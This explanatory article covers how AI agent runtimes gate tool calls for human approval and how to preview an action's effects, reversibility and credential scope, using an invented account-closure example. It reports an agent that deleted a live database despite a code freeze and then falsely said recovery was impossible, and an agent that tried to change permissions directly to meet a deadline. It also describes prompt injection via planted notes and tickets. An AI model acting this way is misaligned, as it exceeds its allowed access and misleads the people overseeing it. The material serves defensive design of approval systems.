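# Showing what an AI agent's action will do before a person approves it: blast radius, reversibility and credential scope

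## What an approval request shows and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and change things outside the conversation, such as files, mailboxes, customer records and payment systems. Because an agent can delete data, send messages or spend money on its own, the companies that build agents often make the software pause before certain steps, show a person what it will do next and wait for a yes or a no. Security researchers call this runtime approval. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found runtime approval in 15.

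An approval request works as a safeguard only if the person can tell from the screen what will happen after they approve. Often they can't, because the screen usually shows the instruction the agent has written, and it can be hard to tell from an instruction what its effects will be.

### How a proposed action becomes a real one

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments. The software around the model, called the runtime, checks the call, asks for approval if the rules require it, and executes it. For example, in the command-line tool from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, the model writes the command, and the developer's application runs it and returns the output.

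Many runtimes reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for messages between runtimes and tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the July 2026 version. Each tool sits on a server, and the runtime contains a client that communicates with that server. The client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a description and a schema defining the arguments it accepts. When the model picks a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the arguments. In the specification's example, the name is `get_weather` and the only argument is a location, New York. The server runs the operation and returns a result, which the client passes to the model.

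Nothing in that example describes the call's consequences. A tool's definition can include annotations, which are optional properties that describe how the tool behaves in general, not what a particular call will do. Whoever writes a malicious tool also writes its annotations, and MCP requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. MCP recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call and that clients show the tool's inputs before sending them, but it makes no such recommendation about showing the call's effects.

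Before a call runs, a rule or program called a gate decides whether to allow it, block it or send it to a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks each call against deny rules first, then rules that require a prompt, then rules that allow the call, and it applies the first match. A broad ban on Amazon cloud commands therefore blocks even a command that a narrower rule would allow. Anthropic explains that the program enforces these rules, not the model, so a written instruction to the model affects what it attempts but not what the program permits. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a similar arrangement as a general pattern, in which calls that the rules neither forbid nor allow go to a person.

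A call can be well formed and still be wrong to run. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin course slides, separates four checks: whether the software can interpret the fields, which is all a schema settles; whether the named objects exist; whether this agent may request this effect; and whether a person accepted this exact effect.

If the gate sends the call to a person, the runtime has to pause and save its state. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool and returns the pending item with a saved state. The developer's application approves or rejects the item, and the same run resumes from that state. The wait can be long. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for company systems, the agent can work on other tasks in the meantime. The system stores the tool name, the parameters and a risk assessment before it notifies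 the approver. After approval, the runtime continues from the stored copy, which keeps the parameters from changing, though the records they refer to can still change during the wait.

If the person refuses, the agent receives the refusal and may try another route. Claude Code also offers "Yes, and don't ask again" on many prompts. That answer creates a standing grant, which approves later actions of a stated kind as well as the one on the screen. For a shell command, Claude Code saves the grant as a rule for future sessions in the same code repository, so approving one command can allow a different one to run days later without a prompt.

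### What appears on the screen

The approval screen appears when the runtime pauses for a person's permission to run a tool call. Claude Code's prompt for a shell command is a typical example. Under the title "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands), it shows the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, the question of whether to proceed, and the possible answers.

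A programmer can probably decide about that one in a few seconds. But according to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, the runtime gives the approval screen the tool's name and the inputs the model supplied, which for a shell command include both the command and its description. Because the agent wrote both, the description isn't independent evidence, and it is likely to repeat any misunderstanding the agent has about what the command does.

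Some requests show less. In OpenAI's guide, a support agent has a tool for cancelling customer orders, and the sample code prints "Approval required" and the tool's name but not the order number. This is only sample code, and another OpenAI sample passes on the arguments too. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* explains that Bedrock, Amazon's service for building agents, returns the function name and parameter values for a person to accept or refuse. The developer's application has to supply anything further.

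Wang and colleagues sorted the systems in their survey by how much the approver sees. ChatGPT Actions and the default mode of Manus, a general-purpose agent, show the least, requesting permission without context. The next level shows the raw text of the command, and the one after that adds an explanation of its risk. The fullest displays show a file before and after the change, an outline of the agent's whole plan, or a summary that expands on demand. However, before-and-after views appear with file edits, and outlines with the approval of entire plans. Wang and colleagues found the information shallowest in the everyday case, a single raw command on one line.

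An approval request for a file edit can show the edit's immediate effect just by displaying the call's arguments, which are the old text and the new text. For many other actions, the arguments only identify the things that will change.

### A request to close 1,240 accounts

Consider an invented company with 52,000 customer accounts. Some belong to people who started a trial, hold a little unused credit and no longer log in. A manager asks the company's support agent to tidy these up. The agent searches the records and proposes to close 1,240 trial accounts and refund their credit, an average of $12 each. A typical runtime would present the request roughly like this:

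```
Tool:   close_accounts
Input:  {
          "plan": "trial",
          "inactive_days": 90,
          "refund_unused_credit": true,
          "reason": "Close 1,240 inactive trial accounts"
        }

Allow this action? (y/n)
```

The settings are readable enough, but the number 1,240 appears only in the `reason` field, which the agent filled in. The tool will act on whichever accounts match the filter, and nothing on the screen confirms that there are 1,240 of them. The screen also doesn't show the total of 52,000, the $12, or what "close" does to the data in an account.

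The same problem arises with build commands. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete the results of the last build and build again. The project's Makefile defines what "clean" deletes. In one of the paper's two workspaces it deletes a folder of build results, and in the other it deletes the source code and the repository's history. The command is identical in both, so an approver can't tell from the command alone which deletion will happen.

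Even full knowledge of the present state may not be enough to judge a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name doesn't reveal a problem. Sending the file is forbidden because of where its contents came from several steps earlier and because of the restriction the user stated at the start, but a conventional prompt shows neither.

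Cloud providers know about the gap. AWS lists it among its common anti-patterns: a reviewer who sees only the proposed action, without the data behind it or its potential consequences, is performing a formality. (Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, by Anthropic's figures as Wu and colleagues cite them, though that number alone can't show how many of the approvals were wrong.)

For the 1,240 accounts, the bare request leaves the approver with four things to find out:

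- What will change? This covers the accounts that match the filter and whatever depends on them, such as stored files or scheduled messages.
- What does the credential allow? The runtime executes the call with some key, token or login. Its credential scope is everything it allows its holder to do, whether or not the task needs it.
- What will it cost, in refunds and in any fees that come with them?
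- Can anybody undo it? Reversibility concerns whether someone can restore the earlier state, who that is, until when, and what would be left over. Reopening an account and recovering a refund may well have different answers.

Making the request more exact is a partial remedy. The UT Austin slides contrast approval of a goal ("fix grades and notify everyone"), where the agent discovers the targets and values as it goes, with approval of a prepared intent. Their example, an intent to publish a make-up quiz, names the course, the quiz, the one student concerned, and the opening and closing times. It also requires that nobody has attempted the quiz and that it is still unpublished when the action runs. Under this approach, the support agent would submit a list of 1,240 account numbers instead of a filter. That would settle the targets before approval, but the approver still wouldn't know what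 happens to a closed account's data or whether anyone could get it back.

### Two meanings of "blast radius"

Engineers use "blast radius" to mean the extent of the harm something could do, but they apply it to two different quantities. It can refer to what a particular action would change if it ran, or to the most damage anyone could do with the agent's access. Huang and Zhou use the second sense when they describe blast radius control as nested limits on the maximum damage from any single action. These limits start with a sandbox around the process, followed by restrictions on files and network, then caps on request rate and spending.

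In the invented case, the proposed action covers 1,240 accounts, if the agent has counted correctly. But if the agent's key can close any account, it could close up to 52,000.

Both numbers matter, but for different decisions. Whoever issues the key should consider the ceiling. The approver is judging one action, and the ceiling is the same for every action taken with that key. A warning about 52,000 accounts would therefore appear even on a request to close a single account, and approvers would soon learn nothing from it. From here on, "blast radius" means only what one proposed action would change if it ran, including its indirect effects, and the ceiling is part of credential scope.

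### Honest mistakes and misled agents

An approver guards against two sources of harm. Wu and colleagues include both in their threat model, the list of dangers their system should withstand.

The first is a mistake by the agent, with no attacker involved. The UT Austin slides describe a case from July 2025 on Replit, a platform on which an agent writes and runs software for the user. On day nine of an eleven-day project, after repeated instructions to freeze the code, the agent ran `npm run db:push` against the live database and deleted records on about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. It then falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. No person had seen the exact change before it ran. Even if an approval prompt had shown the command, a person in the middle of a long project might easily have said yes, because the command doesn't name the database it will reach. One credential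 reached both the development and the live system, and Wang and colleagues likewise trace the incident to a configuration that gave a development task write access to live resources.

The second source of harm is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in a document, message or web page and wrongly follows it as an instruction. In the invoice case, the raw rows got into `report.csv` because the agent obeyed instructions planted in a vendor's note. A support agent is similarly exposed because it reads what customers write. A ticket with the right wording might lead it to widen the filter while the `reason` field still refers to 1,240 inactive trials.

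How far an approver can rely on the agent's description depends on whether the agent made an honest mistake or was attacked. After an honest mistake, the description is at least evidence of what the agent was trying to do, and a mismatch with the arguments may reveal the error. An attacker who can steer the action may also be able to steer the description. Hossain and colleagues therefore build their approval screen from a separate record of the calls the agent issued and their effects, and never from the agent's account of them. In the account-closing example, someone other than the agent has to count the accounts the filter matches.

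## Working out what an action will change

Before anyone can count what the account closure would change, somebody has to decide what belongs in the count. The blast radius of an action begins with the objects the call changes directly, which in the invented case are the account records that match the filter. It also includes everything that changes because those records change. Indirect effects usually come about in one of four ways:

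- Cascading deletes. A database designer can link two tables so that deleting a record in one also deletes every record in the other that refers to it. Deleting an account might delete its files this way.
- Triggers, which are small programs inside the database that run whenever a certain table changes. One might subtract each closed account from a running total.
- Notifications, such as an email to the account's owner.
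- Dependent services. A billing program or a partner company's system may receive a message about each closed account and update its own records.

Finding everything an action will change means starting with the direct changes, adding whatever those changes alter automatically, and repeating until nothing new turns up. Each object counts once, even if it turns up twice, as a file shared by two accounts would. Software can do much of this inside a database, because the database keeps a list of its own links and triggers. Emails and messages to other services usually come from application code, and often nobody has a complete list of them. It makes sense to count only the effects that happen automatically. A customer who receives an account closure email might cancel another subscription in annoyance, which would be a real consequence, but no software can count it in advance.

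A preview estimates an action's effects before the action runs on the real system. A runtime can produce one by reading the command, requesting a dry run from the target system, running the action on a copy, or using a model to predict the result.

### Reading the command and its arguments

The cheapest preview uses only the text of the tool call, perhaps together with the conversation that led to it. The output is a judgment such as "this deletes files". Matching the text against a list of patterns takes almost no time, and a language model that reads it needs a few seconds. (The median was 3.3 seconds in tests by Wu and colleagues.)

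For anything beyond a simple file edit, a command's text is a poor guide to what it will change, because many commands can have the same effect and one command can have many effects. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, part of the cause was a filter that checked a command's text without knowing its effects. A rule against deletion has to catch `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other forms. Attackers have also used unusual arguments to make permitted commands write files. One agent in the reports tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory, because the shell reads an unescaped `~` as the home directory. An approver who compared that command with the file's name would have seen a match.

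The tool's own annotations add a little information. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that they can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent (repeating the call changes nothing further) or open-world (the tool reaches outside systems). A "destructive" mark on `close_accounts` would warn the approver that the tool deletes something, but wouldn't show how much.

Wu and colleagues tested how well a language model can judge commands from text alone. They built 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool whose code deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command, but with harmless code in the tool. When the model saw only the commands, 44.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the model blocked 52.0% of the safe versions. When it could also read the whole conversation,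 harm fell to 17.6%, but it blocked 61.8% of the safe versions. The extra text made the model stricter, but as with the two versions of `make clean`, the safe and dangerous tasks differed only in code that the model hadn't seen.

### Asking the target system for a dry run

In a dry run, the system that would carry out the action works through the request and reports what it would do, without doing it. Dry runs are much older than AI agents. Terraform, for example, is a widely used program that creates and changes cloud servers, databases and networks to match a written configuration. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the program reads the current state of the existing objects, compares it with the configuration, and lists the changes that would make them match. This requires the proposed configuration and live access to the system, and produces a list of objects to create,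 change or destroy.

Planning time goes mostly to the requests that read the current state. Users can skip that step, but Terraform then ignores changes people made outside it, and the plan may be incomplete or wrong. Even a full plan has gaps, because some values don't exist until the change happens. Terraform marks these "(known after apply)", as Cloud Posse's *terraform unknown at plan time* explains. These unknown values can inflate the number of changes a plan lists. Spacelift's *Terraform Plan shows changes that are not applied* describes a plan that listed "4 to change", but Terraform changed only one object.

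A different difficulty arises in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, where the checks run during a preview may themselves change things. In a server-side dry run, the user sends the request to the real server, which fills in missing settings, checks quotas and permissions, and then discards the result instead of storing it. But operators can add their own checks, and these may call outside programs that keep records or reserve resources. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the server processes a dry run only if all of these checks explicitly declare that they have no side effects during one. The design document, *KEP-576*, specifies that the server rejects the whole request if it meets a check without dry-run support. The user then gets no preview, which is better than one that causes some of the effects it is meant to predict.

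A successful dry run also doesn't show what would happen after the server stored the request. According to the documentation of Knative, software that runs on top of Kubernetes, the controllers that normally act on stored objects do nothing during a dry run, no programs start, and nothing contacts external systems. A dry run can therefore confirm that a request to start a new service is valid without showing whether the service would work.

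Amazon's cloud, AWS, has a comparable feature called a change set, which previews an update to a group of cloud resources. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced DevOps Engineer* notes that creating one costs nothing and that each change carries a replacement value of True, False or Conditional, which matters because replacing a database can destroy its data. However, AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* warns that a change set doesn't guarantee a successful update. Classmethod's *CloudFormation Now Supports Early Validation That Detects Issues Such as Resource Conflicts* reports a test in which a change set passed validation, then failed on execution because a user account already existed.

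For the support agent, the closest equivalent is a database transaction, a group of statements that the database applies together or not at all. The runtime can open a transaction, delete the accounts, count what has disappeared and then roll the transaction back. Cascades and triggers run inside the transaction, so the runtime can count their effects too. It has to look for them, though, because the database's reply to a delete statement usually covers only the table named in the statement.

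This method has drawbacks that a simple query doesn't. The database locks the affected records until the rollback, so anyone else who tries to change them has to wait. The runtime also needs a login that can delete accounts, and a bug that commits the transaction would delete them during the preview. The main omission is anything that happens outside the database. If the application sends closure emails after the transaction commits, the preview neither sends them nor shows that they would be sent. If a trigger contacts an outside service immediately, the rollback can't unsend the message.

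### Running the action on a copy

Another way to preview an action is to actually run it on a copy of everything it might touch and record what changes.

Wu and colleagues built such a system, called Caper, for shell commands. The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files. When the agent proposes a command, Caper takes a snapshot of the container, disconnects the container from the network and runs the command. It records the command's file operations, the processes it starts and the network connections it attempts. Caper condenses this record into a short effects report, and a separate language model compares the report with the user's task. If that model allows the command, Caper keeps the changed container, so the command does not have to run again. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

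In one recorded case, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script that came with the project and whose name suggests a routine dependency check. The effects report showed that the script had read `.env`, which holds credentials, and had tried to reach outside addresses. Nothing in the request or the command indicated that it would do either. The approving model blocked the script.

On the 102 pairs of tasks, adding the effects report to the conversation reduced the share of safe twins blocked from 61.8% to 1.0% and harm from 17.6% to 7.8%. When the report named the changed files but left out their before-and-after text, harm rose to 13.7%, probably because many of the harmful tools kept a file in place and replaced its contents with a stub. In that case, an approver would learn almost nothing from a correct count of "1 file modified". The report added only about half a second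 to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one.

Copying everything for every command would be slow, so most systems share the data that hasn't changed. Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, does this with copy-on-write. The agent sees the ordinary files, but when it opens one for writing, YoloFS makes a separate copy and directs the changes there. At the end, the user sees a list of files added, modified, deleted or renamed anywhere on the machine. This coverage matters because 42% of the harmful cases Zhong and colleagues analysed involved files outside the agent's project, which a preview that copied only the project folder would have missed.

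Someone still has to judge the observed changes. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, YoloFS showed agents what their commands had done, and the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of them. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task.

Databases have an equivalent called a branch. *BranchBench* (2026) defines it as a named, isolated version of the data that users can change independently and that shares as much unchanged data as possible with its parent. A runtime could close the accounts on a branch, compare it with the original and then discard it. At Neon, a database company, agents created 20 times as many branches as human users did, according to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025).

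Current databases handle that volume poorly. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent-style search needed 1,000 steps. Neon completed 3% of them because of its limit on simultaneous branches, and another database, DoltgreSQL, completed 17% before the two-hour deadline. These failures matter less for approval, since one request needs only one branch. The time needed to create a branch matters more, and for many of the systems it was seconds or minutes. That delay would be tolerable for a bulk closure of accounts, but not for every small command.

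Running an action on a copy of a system can't show what happens in systems that weren't copied, and it can cause harm there if the copy stays connected to them. A copy of the support system with working email settings would email 1,240 real customers during the preview to say that their accounts had been closed. The runtime therefore has to replace the mail server and the payment provider with stand-ins that record each request without acting on it. The stand-ins' responses aren't real, so the preview can show that the agent would request 1,240 refunds, but not whether the provider would accept them.

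The preview also shows only one run. Wu and colleagues point out that a program whose behaviour depends on the time, chance or its environment may act differently on its next run, and that an attacker could write a program that detects the sandbox and does nothing harmful inside it. Neither of their two benchmarks includes such an attacker.

### Having a model predict the result

When an action has no dry run and happens in a system that is hard to copy, such as another company's website or a phone app, a language model can still predict the action's effects. The model receives a description of the current state and the proposed action, often with a list of safety rules, and returns a predicted outcome or a warning.

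ToolEmu, a system from 2023, used this idea for testing. A language model simulated the tools by generating plausible results, so researchers could look for risky behaviour without connecting an agent to anything real. Wu and colleagues identify a weakness in using such results for approval: the code behind a call may not do what the model predicts.

More recent systems predict the effects of actions while an agent is working, using a world model, which is a model of how actions change an environment. *SafePred* (2026) applies one to agents that operate a computer, and *SeerGuard* (2026) to agents that operate phone apps. The predictions are meant to reveal harm that only appears some steps later. But *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. Errors can also build up when the model predicts several steps in a row.

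Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested seven prediction models on recorded runs of office-style digital work and simulated household tasks. Each model predicted whether the proposed action, or an action up to five steps later, would break a safety rule. Overall accuracy was often high even when the models missed many of the risky actions. For example, if 10 of 100 actions are risky and a model flags two of those and nothing else, its accuracy is 92%, but it has caught only 20% of the risky actions. For several models, the share of risky actions caught, called recall, dropped sharply for predictions beyond the current action, while accuracy stayed fairly stable.

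The predictions were generally best for the current action, which matters most to an approver. But the test covered whether an action would break a rule, not how many records it would change, so we can infer little from it about whether a model could produce a usable count.

Predictions also make agents more expensive to run. *DreamGuard* (2026) notes the per-action cost of having a language model look ahead, and Zhao and colleagues measured the increase in tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for). Agents doing digital work used about 850,000 tokens per task when each action had to pass a prediction-based check before running, compared with 135,000 without predictions. Part of the increase came from agents revising blocked actions.

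It is less clear whether this makes agents safer. Mandatory checks raised Qwen3.5-27B's safety score, which measures how well an agent keeps to the rules, from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. Zhao and colleagues then reversed the predictions, so the agent was warned about safe actions and reassured about risky ones. Its safety score rose further, to 90.1, but its task-completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a higher safety score isn't good evidence that the predictions were right.

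Two experiments compared predicted effects with observed ones, and observation was not better on every measure. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions with the results of running each action in a sandbox, the safety score was 84.7, almost the same as with predictions. In Wu and colleagues' tests, harm occurred in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks with predicted effects and 7.8% with observed effects, a difference of four tasks out of 102. But the model blocked 61.8% of the tasks' safe counterparts when it used predictions, compared with 1.0% when it used observed effects. The main advantage of observation in these tests was letting safe actions through, which would spare a human approver many needless warnings.

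### An ordinary commit with a hidden effect

A command can have hidden effects even without an attacker or a badly written tool. Programmers use Git to record versions of a project. A command such as `git commit -m "wip"` saves only the changes that the programmer has selected, or "staged". Many projects also have hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments. Suppose a hook stages every changed file in the project by running `git add -A` before each commit. An approver who reads the commit command would expect it to save only the selected changes, but it would also save any other changed file, such as a half-finished file of private notes.

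In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested a repository with such a hook. In 9 of 20 runs (45%, 95% confidence interval 26% to 66%), the approved commit had wider effects than its text stated.

Reading the command won't reveal the extra file, because the command doesn't mention the hook. Git has a dry-run option for commits, but it lists the changes staged at that moment and doesn't run this hook, so it would leave out the extra file. A model could predict the effect if someone gave it the hook's code. Running the commit on a copy of the project shows the extra file if the copy includes the hook.

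### Counting the effects of the account closure

For the 1,240 accounts, no single method gives the whole answer, and the runtime has to combine them.

The runtime starts with a query that applies the same filter as the tool call. The query only reads data, so it is safe to run on the live system. It finds 1,240 matching accounts, the same number the agent gave. The runtime then compares those accounts with the billing records and finds that 38 belong to paying customers. In this invented company, these customers moved to a paid account but kept their original trial account, where they still store old files. They rarely open the trial accounts, so those accounts met the test for inactivity.

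This finding depended on somebody deciding beforehand that the preview should check for paying customers. Confirming the total of 1,240 would only have reassured the approver. A company that builds previews therefore has to choose the breakdowns that matter in its business, such as whether an account is paid, is under a legal hold or was used this week.

Next, a rolled-back transaction shows that closing the accounts would delete their records and, by cascade, 4,960 files. Finally, the runtime closes the accounts on a copy of the support system, with stand-ins for the mail server and the payment provider, and records an email and a refund request for each account. The copy also tries to notify a partner company's system but can't reach it.

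| Effect | Total | Of which for the 38 paying customers | How the runtime found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account records deleted | 1,240 | 38 | Query on live data |
| Files deleted | 4,960 | 410 | Rolled-back transaction |
| Emails sent | 1,240 | 38 | Run on a copy |
| Refunds requested | 1,240 | 38 | Run on a copy |
| Changes in the partner's system | Not determined | Not determined | The copy could not reach it |

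Reducing the table to one risk score can hide the fact that matters most. Suppose the score is the number of known effects, which is 8,680. If the agent leaves out the 38 paying customers, the score falls by only 6%, to 8,156, although the new request avoids the mistake that should worry the approver most. A newsletter to 8,680 subscribers would get the same score as the original request, even though it wouldn't delete anything.

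The company could give some effects more weight, such as by counting a paying customer's file as 100 ordinary ones. That would help in this case, but the score would depend on weights the approver probably can't see, and enough emails would still count as much as a deleted customer. A score may help software sort many requests, but a person deciding on one request needs the separate counts, because each can be addressed differently: by leaving out the 38 accounts, saving the files first, or rewording the email.

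### Reporting what the preview could not determine

If the runtime left the last row of the table out of the preview, the approver would reasonably assume that the closure had no effects outside the company.

Existing tools handle missing information in several ways. Terraform keeps the affected item in its plan and marks the value as unknown. Amazon's change sets label a replacement "Conditional" when it may or may not happen. When Caper shortens its effects report to fit a length limit, it keeps the statement of whether the command finished, the number of omitted events, any simulated responses and any explicit uncertainties. It also instructs the approving model not to treat the absence of an observed network connection as proof that the command is safe.

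The preview should show "0 emails" only if the method could have detected an email. A rolled-back transaction can't detect one that the application sends later, so in that case the preview should show "emails: not checked". If a run on a copy times out after 900 of the 1,240 accounts, the preview should give the effects as minimums and state that 340 accounts were not examined. It should also label numbers predicted by a model, since they otherwise look the same as counted ones.

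When the preview can't determine an effect, the approver can act more easily if it gives the effect's likely size and the reason it is unknown. For the partner's system, the runtime could report: "Not determined. The closure sends 1,240 deletion notices to the partner. The preview could not check what the partner does with them." The approver then knows to ask the partner.

Some unknowns, such as an unknown target in the UT Austin slides, should stop an action before it reaches an approver. The system halts and returns the reason, a record of the state it observed and a proposed corrected action, which it prepares but does not execute. If the runtime couldn't work out which accounts the filter matched, the approver would have no definite action to approve.

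## What the agent's credentials allow

The preview of the account closure counts the effects of that one call, not of other calls the agent could make with the same key. In the invented company, the support agent's key can delete any of the 52,000 customer accounts, though the request covers only 1,240. If the agent gets its next filter wrong, or follows an instruction planted in a customer's ticket, the key will still let it delete the wrong accounts.

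The approver should therefore see credential scope separately from the proposed action, because problems with the two need different responses. If the agent asks to read one customer's address using a key that can delete every account, the action is harmless, but someone should replace the key with a more limited one. If the agent asks to delete 1,240 accounts with a key that works only on those accounts, the key is fine, and the approver has to decide whether the accounts should be deleted.

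### Working out effective permissions

A credential's effective permissions are what the target system will actually let its holder do, once the system has combined all the rules that apply. These rules usually come from several places:

- Roles. An administrator gives the agent a role, such as "support assistant", which comes with a list of permitted operations.
- Inherited rights. A role can belong to a group, and a file to a folder. Permissions on the group or folder then extend to everything inside it.
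- Resource policies. An administrator can attach rules to a resource itself, such as a storage folder that anyone in the company may read.
- Delegated user authority. When the agent acts for a person, the system may also check what that person can do.

Many systems, including Amazon's cloud, deny a request unless a rule allows the operation. A rule that forbids the operation overrides any rule that allows it.

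In the invented company, the "support assistant" role allows the agent to read and edit accounts. An administrator added that role to a group called "account operations" so that the agent could merge duplicate accounts. The group's permissions also include deletion, and no rule on the accounts forbids it. The agent can therefore delete any account, even though deletion isn't in its own role's list of operations.

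The manager's own permissions don't limit what the agent can do for her. Suppose she may delete only the company's 6,000 trial accounts. If the support system allowed only what both she and the agent could do, the most accounts the agent could delete for her would fall from 52,000 to 6,000. But the agent uses its own key, so she can ask it to delete accounts that she couldn't delete herself. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a trusted program to use its privileges for a person who doesn't have them.

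An agent can go beyond its assigned task even without an attacker. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala describes a test of an agent that was supposed to file requests for access to company dashboards. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly.

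### Policy simulators and automated analysis

Rules combine in ways that are hard to follow, so some systems, including Amazon's cloud, have a policy simulator that works out the result. An administrator chooses an identity, an operation and a resource, and the simulator evaluates the rules and returns "allowed" or "denied" without performing the operation. A runtime could use a simulator to check whether the support agent's key can delete a particular account.

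A simulator is less suited to finding everything the credentials allow, because each question covers only one operation on one account. Checking ten operations on 52,000 accounts would take 520,000 questions. Automated policy analysis avoids this by translating the rules into logical formulas. A program called a solver then looks for any request that the rules would allow and that fits a description, such as "this key deletes an account that isn't a trial". The solver either finds an example or proves that none exists. Amazon's uses of this method include finding storage that people outside a company can reach.

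Both kinds of tool evaluate the rules they receive, which may not be all the rules that matter. For example, the agent's key might permit only a call to `close_accounts`, while the program behind that tool logs in to the database with a password that lets it delete anything. An analysis of the key alone would miss the access that password gives. Vuppala recommends querying the application for what a particular user's account can do, and he warns that a test with a different account does not show what that user can access.

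Permissions can also combine across agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing these combinations before a company puts its agents to work. For example, one agent might be allowed to copy customer files into a shared folder, and another to email anything in that folder. Together they can send customer files outside the company, which neither can do alone. An approver who sees only the second agent's credential would have no reason to suspect this.

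### Why an OAuth scope name reveals little

Many agents reach a person's mailbox, calendar or files through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an online account without learning its password. The person logs in to the service and agrees to a list of permissions. The service then issues an access token, which the program attaches to every request. Each permission is called a scope and covers a set of operations.

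A scope usually identifies a kind of operation, not the things the operation will affect. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that finer scopes can't fix this, because a user's task also determines the values, such as which file to send and to whom. The service can't distinguish one permitted action from another. If the support system had a scope called `accounts.close`, a token with that scope could close one account or all 52,000.

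Even the operations that a scope permits can be hard to guess from its name. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) compares Google Calendar scopes by listing the methods, or individual operations, that each one permits. `events.readonly` sounds broader than `events.public.readonly` but permits fewer methods. Counting methods is an imperfect measure, though, because a scope that permits more methods may still give access to fewer events.

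Two scopes may also differ without either being clearly safer. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. A program that needs to read the basic details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, can use either of two scopes. `bigquery` permits 286 methods across 10 services, including ones that change data. `cloud-platform.read-only` permits 565 methods across 27 services but is Google's read-only credential. An approver worried about damage would prefer `cloud-platform.read-only`, while one worried about leaks might prefer `bigquery`.

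Risk labels aren't enough to choose between such permissions. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4, with 4 the highest. For one task, Xu found two sufficient permissions that were both rated 4, but one gives access to 355 operations and the other to 11. A screen that displayed only "level 4" would make them look the same.

### Narrower credentials

When companies set up an agent, they often give it every credential its job might require. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan argues for issuing credentials according to the current task instead, because an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have. A company can restrict a credential by time, the parties involved, the operation and its target, or the amount spent.

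Time is the simplest limit on a credential. A short-lived credential stops working after a set period, often minutes, so a copy left in a file soon becomes useless. But expiry doesn't restrict what the holder can do before then, and even a one-minute key lasts long enough to send a single call that closes 52,000 accounts.

OAuth Token Exchange, also known as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next step. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish two arrangements. With impersonation, the agent receives a token that identifies only the manager, and the support system can't tell them apart. With delegation, the token identifies both, so the system can record that the agent closed the accounts on the manager's behalf. In the invented company, delegation would work like this:

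1. The runtime holds a token that represents the manager, called the subject token, and one that represents the agent, called the actor token.
2. It sends both to the authorization server, the program that issues tokens, and requests a token for closing accounts in the support system.
3. The authorization server checks the tokens and its own rules. If it agrees, it issues a new token that names the manager and the agent and expires soon.
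4. The runtime attaches the new token to the call, and the support system decides whether to accept it.

The standard allows this but doesn't guarantee it, because the actor token is optional and the authorization server decides whether the new token names both parties. A draft specification, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, reports that practice is inconsistent and proposes fixed fields for the person who authorised the action and the agent that carries it out.

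A token exchange can also produce a broader token than the runtime expects. If the runtime asks for three scopes at four services, it is asking for every scope at every service, or 12 combinations. The original tokens normally stay valid after the exchange, so the runtime has to keep them where the agent can't read them. Otherwise, the agent could use the broad original token instead of the narrow new one.

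Token exchange still relies on scopes, which can't easily specify a target. Rich Authorization Requests, or RFC 9396, address this. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, give the example of a payment of 45 euros to a particular merchant, which an ordinary scope can't express. In their standard, a program describes the access it wants in a structured form. A request to close one account might look like this:

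```
{
  "type": "customer_account",
  "actions": ["close"],
  "identifier": "account-20417"
}
```

The `type` field determines how the other fields are interpreted. `actions` lists the permitted operations, and `identifier` names the one resource they apply to. The authorization server shows the request to the user and, if the user consents, issues a token with those limits. The support system then has to enforce the limits, for example by refusing to close account 20418.

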